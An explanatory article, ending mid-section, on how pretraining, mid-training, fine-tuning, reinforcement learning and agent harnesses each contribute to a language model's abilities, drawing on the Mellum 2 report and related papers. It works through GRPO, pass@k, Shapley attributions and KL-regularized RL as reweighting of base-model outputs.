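# How pretraining, reinforcement learning and agent harnesses share the work in AI systems

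## The parts of an AI system: base model, further training and agent harness

Current AI systems start with a base model, a large neural network that has learned only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. Further training then adjusts the same network so that it follows requests, reasons at length and uses other programs. Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The harness is ordinary software that supplies the finished network with text, executes the commands the network writes and returns the results.

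Researchers disagree about where an AI system's abilities come from. Some think the base model already has nearly all the knowledge and skill, and that further training and the harness only make it reliable. Others think reinforcement learning can add abilities the base model lacked, or that much of the skill attributed to the model comes from the harness.

Mellum 2, a coding assistant from the software company JetBrains, is a useful example of how a system is made because *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) gives the amounts of data and many of the scores along the way. The model is small and open, with about 12 billion parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers of a network), about 2.5 billion of which are used to process any one token. Frontier laboratories publish far less about their own systems, and the proportions in those systems may well differ.

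### Pretraining

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Mellum 2 has a vocabulary of 98,304 of them. At each position in a document the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights start out random, so the first predictions are close to worthless, with each token getting a chance of very roughly one in 98,304. Training then works to lower a loss:

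$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gave to that token. The loss is large when this probability is small. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. Kojic and colleagues' schedule had 323,459 of these steps, covering about 10.6 trillion tokens.

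A network can only get better at predicting the next token by learning whatever makes text predictable. A closing bracket follows from syntax. The word after "the capital of Peru is" depends on a fact, the last line of a worked sum depends on arithmetic, and the body of a function depends on its name and comment. Nobody has to label any of this, since the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The choice of text therefore matters a great deal. In the first phase of Mellum 2's pretraining, about 70 per cent of the data was web and general text and 23 per cent was code; by the last phase, code made up 59 per cent. The team also rearranged many documents so that the model had to fill in a missing middle from the text on both sides, which is what a programmer needs when completing code at the cursor.

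After pretraining, the model solved 81.7 per cent of the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark and 41.5 per cent of the short programming tasks in HumanEval. It was still not an assistant, because a base model continues text and may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, as a quiz page would. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observes that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no examples, yet produce correct, well-formed solutions to hard problems if sampled enough times.

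### Mid-training

Many developers now add mid-training, a further round of next-token prediction on selected data, between pretraining and the later stages. For coding agents, they do this partly because the agents must handle long texts. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, explain that pretraining usually runs on stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, whereas a whole code repository, or the record of an agent at work in one, can fill tens or hundreds of thousands. Kojic and colleagues extended the length of text Mellum 2 could handle from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens by training it on about 117 billion more tokens, a mixture of late pretraining data and recorded agent sessions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order for Cursor's commercial coding agent, with continued pretraining before RL.

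Singhal and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA also measured how much mid-training helps. They gave one of the company's Nemotron models 500 billion tokens of mid-training, mostly proposed code changes and whole repositories, with agent sessions making up a tenth of the data. They then fine-tuned this model and a copy without mid-training in the same way. Mid-training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software projects, from 60.7 to 64.5 per cent, and on a multilingual version from 55.8 to 62.8. In a smaller trial with 100 billion tokens, they left out the agent sessions, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 3.8 points to less than one. Most of this model's improvement therefore seems to have come from the examples of agents using tools and recovering from errors, rather than from the additional code.

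### Supervised fine-tuning, chains of thought and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the text predictor to answer users. The model trains on example conversations with the same kind of loss as before, but the loss is calculated only on the assistant's side. Kojic and colleagues assembled examples of general chat, programming tasks, tool use, refusals of harmful requests and long agent sessions. They also had to include examples of the model giving its own name, because without them early versions identified themselves as a Google product, although the team had used no Google model to generate training data.

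The team made two variants from the same base model. The Instruct variant answers directly, while the Thinking variant first writes out step-by-step working, called a chain of thought. Because the network predicts each token from all the tokens before it, later steps can build on partial results already written, and the model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more. Fine-tuning used about 47 billion tokens for Instruct and 167 billion for Thinking. On two basic programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the base model averages 49.3 per cent and the Instruct variant 76.2 per cent. The team evaluated the base and fine-tuned models in separate suites, so the gap is only indicative, but the rise is large for a stage that used less than a hundredth as much data as pretraining.

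People can write the example answers, but another model often does. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. In the simplest version, a developer samples answers from the teacher, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student can learn ways of solving problems that it would rarely or never have found on its own, which is why Yue and colleagues treat distillation as fundamentally different from RL, where the model learns from its own attempts. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid in which developers train several specialist models, for terminal use or web coding for instance, and then merge their skills into one student by distillation on text that the student itself has generated.

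### Reinforcement learning from preferences and from checkable answers

A model that learns by imitation sees good answers but gets no feedback on its own answers, and RL provides that feedback. The older form of RL in language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes its several stages. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes less compute and trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods suit qualities such as tone, clarity and helpfulness, for which no program can compute the right answer.

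For code and mathematics, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can often replace the human judge with unit tests or a known solution. Kojic and colleagues skipped RLHF, arguing that all their prompts could be checked automatically and that errors in a reward model could swamp the training signal. They used about 260,000 prompts, from competitive programming to calendar management. Their checking software does include a language model that grades free-form answers, so the distinction between the two methods is less sharp in practice.

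Their algorithm is a variant of GRPO, group relative policy optimization, and one step of it is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The model writes four answers, and a program runs the tests on each. The first passes and the other three fail, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The advantage of an answer is its score relative to the rest of the group:

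| Answer | Score | Advantage over the group mean | Advantage over the mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

Textbook GRPO uses the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The Mellum 2 recipe takes the version in the last column, without the division. In either case the update moves the weights, to a first approximation, along

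$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the $i$-th answer, $A_i$ its advantage and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model gives to the answer. Every token of the first answer becomes a little more likely in its context, and every token of the failed ones a little less. The procedure has no means of telling which line of the successful program was the clever one, so it rewards them all alike. A clipping rule keeps each step small: in Mellum 2's case, once a token's probability has risen to 1.28 times its old value, or fallen to 0.8 times, the same batch pushes it no further in that direction.

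If all four answers had failed, or all four had passed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. Kojic and colleagues discard such groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL on language models, makes the general point that RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

The Instruct variant went through 500 steps of RL, each with 256 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. Its score rose from 43.1 to 66.3 per cent on tool use over several turns (the BFCL v3 benchmark), and from 30.9 to 37.2 on recent competitive programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Its score in competition mathematics rose from 29.9 to 41.7, or about seven more problems out of sixty. Its score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 77.4 to 78.1. These results fit the view that knowledge comes from pretraining and RL teaches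 the model to use it, but only 9 per cent of the RL prompts were knowledge questions, so the flat score partly reflects what the team chose to train.

RL also reinforces habits that nobody asked for when they accompany correct answers. In an early run, the Instruct variant began to fill its answers with long reasoning, full of second thoughts and words like "wait", although the team had removed the reasoning from its fine-tuning examples. Kojic and colleagues reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many of these words, and the average number in a mathematics answer fell from 7.3 to 0.6.

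### Adapters

The updates described so far can alter every weight in the network. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. LoRA replaces such a matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

and trains only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, where the rank $r$ is a small number. For a square matrix as wide as Mellum 2's layers, $d$ is 2,304 and $W$ holds about 5.3 million numbers. With $r = 8$ the adapter holds 36,864, or 0.7 per cent as many. The product $BA$ is as large as $W$, but it can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions. A developer can store the adapter as a separate file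 and attach or remove it at will, which makes adapters a natural test case for the idea that further training adds a small, separable part.

### Counting successes: pass@k

A single accuracy figure hides the difference between a model that cannot solve a problem and one that solves it on one attempt in fifty. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, an evaluator usually draws a larger number $n$ of answers, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

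$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. In the example above, $n$ is 4 and $c$ is 1, so pass@1 is 1/4. Three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 1/2. Pass@4 is 1. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on a benchmark of two problems, model A solves each problem once in every four attempts, while model B always solves the first problem and never the second. Model B leads by 50 per cent to 25 at k = 1, but model A leads by 100 per cent to 50 at k = 4. Yue and colleagues reported such reversals between base models and their RL-trained versions, though the meaning of that result is disputed. They also caution that in mathematics a faulty argument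 can reach the right number by luck, and that at an astronomically large k even random tokens would contain a solution, so k has to stay within what someone could feasibly sample.

### The harness

The trained network still only maps text to text. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model together with its harness, and divides the harness into six parts: the observations the model receives, the contents of its context, the loop that controls the run, the available actions, the storage of state, and the checks on the results.

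One turn of OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows the parts working together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model's first output contains some reasoning and a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the shell tool and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The model cannot run the command, so the harness runs it, appends the call and the file's contents to the prompt, and queries the model again. The next output may be another tool call, perhaps to edit the file, or a message that ends the turn by telling the user the diagram is in place.

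The model's weights don't change during this process. Apart from its weights, the model has only the prompt to work from, and the prompt grows with every call. Each model can take in only a limited number of tokens, so the harness must also keep the prompt within that limit. For example, when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the history.

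Developers also train models inside harnesses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes RLVR that scores whole working sessions. The model makes 64 attempts at each software problem in an existing harness called OpenHands, with up to 200 turns per attempt. A model can come to depend on the harness it trained in, so the KAT-Coder-V2.5 team varied the harness during RL.

### LeCun's cake

The question of how much each kind of learning contributes is older than these systems. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave the best-known analogy in 2016. He said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) dates the remark to that year's NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The analogy is probably somewhat older, because Information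 Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief* quotes him using it to counter excited claims about AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and he was already referring to his own earlier statements.

In the slides for a January 2017 talk, *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) based his argument on how much information the training signal contains. He estimated a few bits for some samples in pure RL, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits in predicting one part of the input from another, though he called these last bits unreliable. He had video in mind more than text, and he thought nobody yet knew how to make the cake. Next-token prediction on very large corpora later filled that role for language. His figures compare how much a machine has to predict under each method, not how much ability each method adds.

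RL's share of training has grown since then, especially in the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, both trained with large-scale RLVR. It is still the smaller part in at least one well-documented case. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base stages of its open 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days and all further training took about nine. The team then ran the RL for longer and released the improved model as Olmo 3.1.

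## What a division of labour would mean

The statement that an AI system's capabilities come from pretraining can mean at least five things:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Information | Most of the information in the finished system entered during pretraining. |
| Dependence | Nothing that comes later works without a pretrained model. |
| Elicitation | The later stages only make reliable what the base model could already do. |
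| Size | The change after pretraining is small. |
| Separability | A developer can detach what the later stages added and use it with another base model. |

These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true while another is false. A safe's twenty-digit code contains about 66 bits, far less than an encyclopedia, yet someone who knows the whole encyclopedia still can't open the safe. If a developer fine-tuned a model on that code, nearly all the model's information would still come from pretraining, and the change to the model would be tiny. But the model could now produce the code, which it couldn't have found before in any feasible number of guesses. The claims about information and size would therefore be true, and the claim about elicitation would be false.

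If the later stages only elicit abilities that the base model already has, then they depend on the base model. But they can depend on it and still add new abilities. A child must be able to read to learn chemistry from a textbook, but learning to read doesn't teach the child chemistry.

A claim about the size of RL's contribution should specify what is being measured. In LeCun's cake analogy RL was the cherry, but RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* notes that with agents its share of compute may be larger than that. RL could take half of a developer's computing budget, alter every weight, and still only raise the frequency of answers the base model already gave. Even a small change may not be separable from the model it was trained on, since an adapter trained on one network may be useless in another.

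"Pretraining" can also mean either a stage or a method. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, treats pretraining as the foundation of capability, but one of its experiments uses the pretraining method, next-token training, to add knowledge after the pretraining stage. Yang continued training Llama 3 8B, an open base model, on 455 million synthetic tokens about 265 documents. The model's accuracy on questions about those documents, without access to the text, rose from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent.

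### Eliciting an ability and creating one

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) classify training by whether it changes the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice, with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes a behaviour already in this set more likely, while creation enlarges the set. They reject the view of SFT as imitation and RL as discovery, because SFT can add new abilities when it takes the form of distillation, and RL that keeps the model close to its starting point mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent.

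A pupil who solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries has a 63 per cent chance of solving one such problem at least once in a thousand tries, and a 95 per cent chance in three thousand. If a few thousand tries count as feasible, a teacher who makes the pupil reliable has elicited an ability. If the limit is ten tries, the same teaching counts as creating one. The distinction depends on how many tries are allowed, so anyone who claims that teaching created an ability has to state that number.

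It also depends on what counts as a solution. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a pupil who guesses at random will be right once in a thousand tries on average, without having any ability that could be elicited. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) therefore proposes checking the reasoning in a random sample of a base model's correct answers and reporting how many were right by accident.

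The definition needs a budget, just as pass@k needs a limit on k, because random typing would eventually solve anything. Someone typing at random on a 27-key keyboard has about one chance in 10<sup>143</sup> of producing a given 100-character proof. Since that chance is not zero, a definition that required only a possibility of success would treat every proof as something the typist could already write, and training could never count as creating anything. Language models raise the same problem, because they give some probability to almost any sequence of tokens.

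No finite test can tell a probability of zero from a very small one. Qu gives an example from a toy task in which models had to chain operations on strings of digits. One small model, Gemma-3-1B, could perform each operation separately but solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. RL then raised its success rate to 48 per cent, averaged over three runs. Before RL, however, the model could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. RL therefore had a few rare successes to build on, although from the test alone it would have looked as if RL had created the ability from nothing.

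Long tasks are harder to classify. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the task about once in a trillion attempts. If RL raises its success on each step to 98 per cent, it completes the task 45 per cent of the time. By the definition above, RL has created the ability to do the whole task, even though it elicited every step. Li and Liu say that tasks requiring a run of unlikely intermediate steps lie behind a barrier. They think crossing it takes something more than a reward for the final answer, such as a search that keeps several partial solutions going, or rewards for useful steps along the way.

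Before RL begins, Qu measures how often the model produces complete solutions and how well it performs each component skill when someone else sets up the step. A model that does well on both needs only amplification. A model that has the skills but rarely produces a complete solution has to learn to combine them. One that also lacks the skills probably needs other training first. Qu concludes that there is no general answer to whether RL creates capabilities, because it depends on what the base model can already do on the task. Qu's experiments used small models and have not yet shown that also measuring the component skills gives better predictions than counting complete solutions alone.

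### The main positions

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is a prominent defender of the elicitation view. His article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season. The team spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. Similarly, he thinks, developers quickly extract behaviour already latent in the base model. His team raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

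Lambert rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, an older idea that further training only changes style. As evidence for his own theory, he notes that RL on a few thousand mathematics prompts can beat supervised training on millions of examples, which he takes as a sign that the model already had the ability. Another explanation is that feedback on a model's own attempts teaches better than examples do. Lambert accepts that further training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and often safer to assume the model was exposed to it in pretraining. That assumption is sensible for a network trained on much of the web, but it makes the theory hard to refute when the pretraining data is secret.

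Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that language models' capabilities still come mostly from imitative learning and much less from RLVR. He compares the two contributions to Mount Everest and an elephant. One of his reasons is that RL conveys little information for the computing time it takes. He accepts that RLVR matters in practice, since a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

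Byrnes and Lambert seem to agree, but they divide training at different points. Byrnes separates imitation from RL, so he groups SFT on human-written solutions with pretraining. Lambert separates the base model from nearly everything that follows, including SFT and even the late, high-quality phase of next-token training. If most of a model's gains came from SFT on new expert solutions, that would be consistent with Byrnes's claim but count against Lambert's.

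A third position is that the earlier stages limit what RL can achieve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the textbook version, in which RL might raise a model's success rate on mathematics problems from 10 per cent to 80 but can make no progress from zero. In this version, the limit depends on the model that enters RL. That model has already been through SFT, so better SFT examples could raise the limit without any change to pretraining.

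*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts numbers on a ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results of RL:

$$R(C) = R_0 + (A_\infty - R_0)\,\sigma\big(\gamma(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{mid}})\big)$$

Here $R$ is the score after an amount $C$ of RL compute, $R_0$ is the score before RL, and $A_\infty$ is the ceiling at which the curve flattens out. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, with its halfway point at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and its steepness set by $\gamma$. In ten runs the fitted ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and a straight-line fit on pretraining loss explained 90 per cent of the variation. The models had only 20 million parameters, since larger ones did not reach their plateau within the available compute. The correlation is good evidence that a better base model allows a higher score after RL. It doesn't show that RL only elicits abilities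 the base model already has, because a trained model could go well beyond anything its base model could produce while its final score still depended on the quality of that base.

Other researchers reply that RL can teach new skills. Qu cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues on models that already knew two functions separately. Through RL, the models learned to apply one function to the result of the other, a combination their earlier training had not included. Li and Liu accept that RL can help create capabilities, but they credit the whole process, including any search, tools or interaction that helps the model find new solutions.

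### The argument for a modular split

The modular split is a stronger idea than any of these positions. It places knowledge and skill in the base model and leaves goals and action to a small part that a developer could separate from it. The argument for it goes roughly as follows:

1. RL reinforces only what the model samples.
2. What the model samples was made likely by pretraining.
3. The later change to the model is small.
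4. The harness adds no skill of its own.
5. So the ability lies in the predictor, and a thin layer directs it.

Premise 1 is nearly true by design for methods such as GRPO, in which the model learns nothing from a prompt if every attempt fails. However, the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding a habit of checking its work on easy problems could also change its answers to hard ones. If the model improved on a class of problems for which it never sampled a correct answer during RL, that would show that RL's gains aren't limited to the kinds of problems on which it rewards correct answers.

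There is also a gap between premises 1 and 2 because they concern different models. RL samples from the current model, while pretraining directly accounts only for the model RL started with. Suppose a base model solves easy problems once in a hundred attempts and hard ones once in a billion. Practice on the easy problems might raise its success rate on the hard ones to one in a hundred, and RL could then reward those successes too. Each successful answer would have been reasonably likely when the model produced it, but pretraining alone would not have made the later ones likely. Evidence of such a progression would refute premise 2. So would evidence that the useful samples are likely because of mid-training or SFT, as may be true of Singhal and colleagues' coding model, which seems to have gained most from recorded agent sessions.

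A researcher testing premise 3 would have to choose a measure of size in advance. The premise would fail on a count of trained values if no small adapter could reproduce the gains of full training, and on a measure of information if the later stages supplied a large share of the total. But even a very small change would not settle whether the conclusion is true, as the example of the code to the safe shows.

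Premise 4 would be false if the harness contained a method that the model could not have produced itself. A harness that passes every chess position to a chess engine is an obvious case, because the skill is in the engine. Written procedures are less clear-cut. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compares GPT-5.4-mini's performance in a harness it had built for itself with its performance in harnesses built by stronger models. On one platform, its score rose by 0.17 with its own harness and by 0.31 with the stronger models' harnesses. The difference may come from skill that the stronger models wrote into the software, or they may be better at drawing out what the smaller model could already do. To tell which, a researcher would need to check whether the smaller model could produce the same procedures within a feasible number of attempts.

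The conclusion also requires the thin layer to be separable from the base model, which none of the four premises establishes. A direct test would pair the same layer with a different or better base model. If the system then lost its ability to act, or acted well only after retraining, the split would not be modular in any useful sense.

### Why percentage shares mislead

One might hope to settle the matter by giving each part a percentage of the credit, but such shares have no unique value when the parts affect one another. In an invented example, a system's success on a benchmark depends as follows on RL and a harness:

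| | No harness | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 5% |
| Base model with RL | 30% | 60% |

RL adds 28 points if the developer adds it first and 55 if the harness is already there. The harness adds 3 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes last. Both orders lead from 2 to 60 per cent, and neither is the correct one. A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts. For RL this gives

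$$\phi_{\text{RL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(30-2) + (60-5)\big] = 41.5$$

and for the harness 16.5. The two values add up to the full gain of 58 points, but their sum conceals the fact that much of the gain appears only when both parts are present.

The harness's apparent effect on RL also depends on the scale used. RL raises success by about twice as many points with the harness as without it. But it multiplies success by 12 with the harness and by 15 without it, so on a ratio scale the harness seems to make RL slightly less effective.

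The example so far assumed the base model was already there, so it gave pretraining no share. Suppose that without pretraining every version of the system would score zero. Pretraining then contributes 2 points if we count what the base model scores alone, and all 60 if we count what the finished system would lose without it. Its Shapley value is 26.5, with 23 for RL and 10.5 for the harness. All these figures are arithmetically correct, so someone could choose one to argue that pretraining does almost everything, or another to argue that it does almost nothing.

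Real systems show the same problem. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) studies search agents, models that look up passages before they answer. It divides the gains from RL among four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query and giving the final answer. In each run, either the RL-trained model or its earlier version performed each role, and the team tested all 16 combinations.

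With the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, RL raised the share of exactly correct answers on a set of factual questions from 12.6 to 44.2 per cent. Using the RL-trained model only for the reasoning added just 0.1 points. But the Shapley value of reasoning was 10.3 points, because the new reasoning helped considerably once the RL-trained model also decided when to search. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with a different RL algorithm, reasoning accounted for minus 27 per cent of the gain and the search decision for 77 per cent.

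The shares also depended on how answers were scored. In another Qwen2.5-7B agent, the final-answer role accounted for 38 per cent of the gain when only exact matches counted as correct, but minus 5 per cent under more lenient scoring. This part of the gain therefore came from putting answers in the required format.

Harness components interact as well. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components and found that some components interfered with one another. The pattern of interference reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, so a component's contribution on one model may be a poor guide to its contribution on another.

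## Reinforcement learning as a reweighting of the base model's outputs

A mathematical argument supports the elicitation view. In RL on language models, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts away from the one they started with. With this penalty, an ideally trained model would give each output its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. RL would then change how often the model gives an answer, but would never add an answer that had been impossible before.

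### Deriving the formula

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before RL and $\pi$ is the model in training. The divergence is zero when the two give the same probability to every output $y$ for the prompt $x$. It grows when $\pi$ often produces outputs that were rare under $\pi_0$. RL then tries to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

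$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

A large $\beta$ heavily penalizes drift from $\pi_0$. In the simplest case $\pi_0$ is a base model, but RL usually starts from a model already trained with SFT, in which case the result applies to that model.

To find the best $\pi$, write both terms as a single sum:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

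The numerators don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. This proof follows *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula by another method and points out that it covers both RLHF and RLVR, which differ only in where the reward comes from.

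In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the formula as a case of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the reward acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. Evidence cannot raise a prior probability of zero, so an output with zero probability under $\pi_0$ keeps zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward.

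### From 0.1 to 90 per cent

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model solves a problem in 0.1 per cent of its attempts. The formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the weights of wrong answers unchanged, and then divides all the weights by $Z$. The odds of success therefore grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. To raise the success rate to 90 per cent, the odds must grow from 1 to 999 to 9 to 1, which is an 8,991-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 8,991 is about 9.1, so $1/\beta$ must be about 9.1 and $\beta$ about 0.11.

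With the same $\beta$, problems of different difficulty would end up as follows:

| Success rate before RL | Success rate under the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

The success rate rises on every problem. The formula also keeps the relative frequencies of correct answers to the same problem unchanged. If one valid proof was ten times as common as another before RL, it is still ten times as common afterwards.

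Li and Liu use the formula to compare two outputs, $y_a$ and $y_b$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_a \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)}{\beta}$$

A rare good answer overtakes a common bad one once the last term outweighs the good answer's initial disadvantage. The change can be abrupt. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the success rate from 13 to 96 per cent. RL can therefore improve a model's results dramatically just by reweighting answers the model could already give.

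### When every attempt fails

The formula takes every possible output into account, but a training program can only score the outputs that the model samples, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from a prompt when they all fail. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the chance of getting at least one success and one failure as

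$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.6 per cent. Of a thousand prompts this hard, about six would produce a success, and the rest would have no effect. Yet the table above shows that the ideal solution would raise the success rate on such problems to 47 per cent. The obstacle here is the difficulty of finding correct answers, rather than the penalty for moving towards them.

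Smaller groups run into the problem at higher success rates. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups give no learning signal. For groups of 16, the size Kojic and colleagues used for Mellum 2, that rate is about 4 per cent. At the worst point in the paper's own training, 85 per cent of groups gave no signal.

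*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's relative performance. Weaker models also fail more often, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the poor performance came from the training signal lost on those problems.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists some remedies, including a method called DAPO, which detects groups with identical scores and samples again. This makes better use of each training step, but a problem the model never solves still gives it no correct answer to learn from.

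*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a simpler change, giving every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. A group of failures then still changes the weights, by making those answers less likely. The paper proves that, on average, this raises the chance of at least one success in the group. The lack of signal from a group of failures therefore comes from comparing answers with the group's mean, and other kinds of RL needn't have it.

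But the new signal is weak where it matters most. The gradient of the success rate is

$$\nabla p = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

so the average push towards success shrinks along with $p$. At 1 in 10,000 it would be easy to lose among the random effects of penalising 64 particular failures. Knowing that 64 proofs are wrong says very little about what a correct one looks like.

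### What the coverage theorems prove

The exploration problem suggests that a base model is useful for RL if it gives reasonable probability to good answers, a property known as coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why next-token prediction produces models with this property. They define a coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

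Here $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means few of the data's answers are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than in the data. Suppose a proof has a probability of 10 per cent in the data and 1 in 10,000 under the model. It is 1,000 times less likely under the model, so it raises the value at $N = 500$ but not at $N = 2{,}000$.

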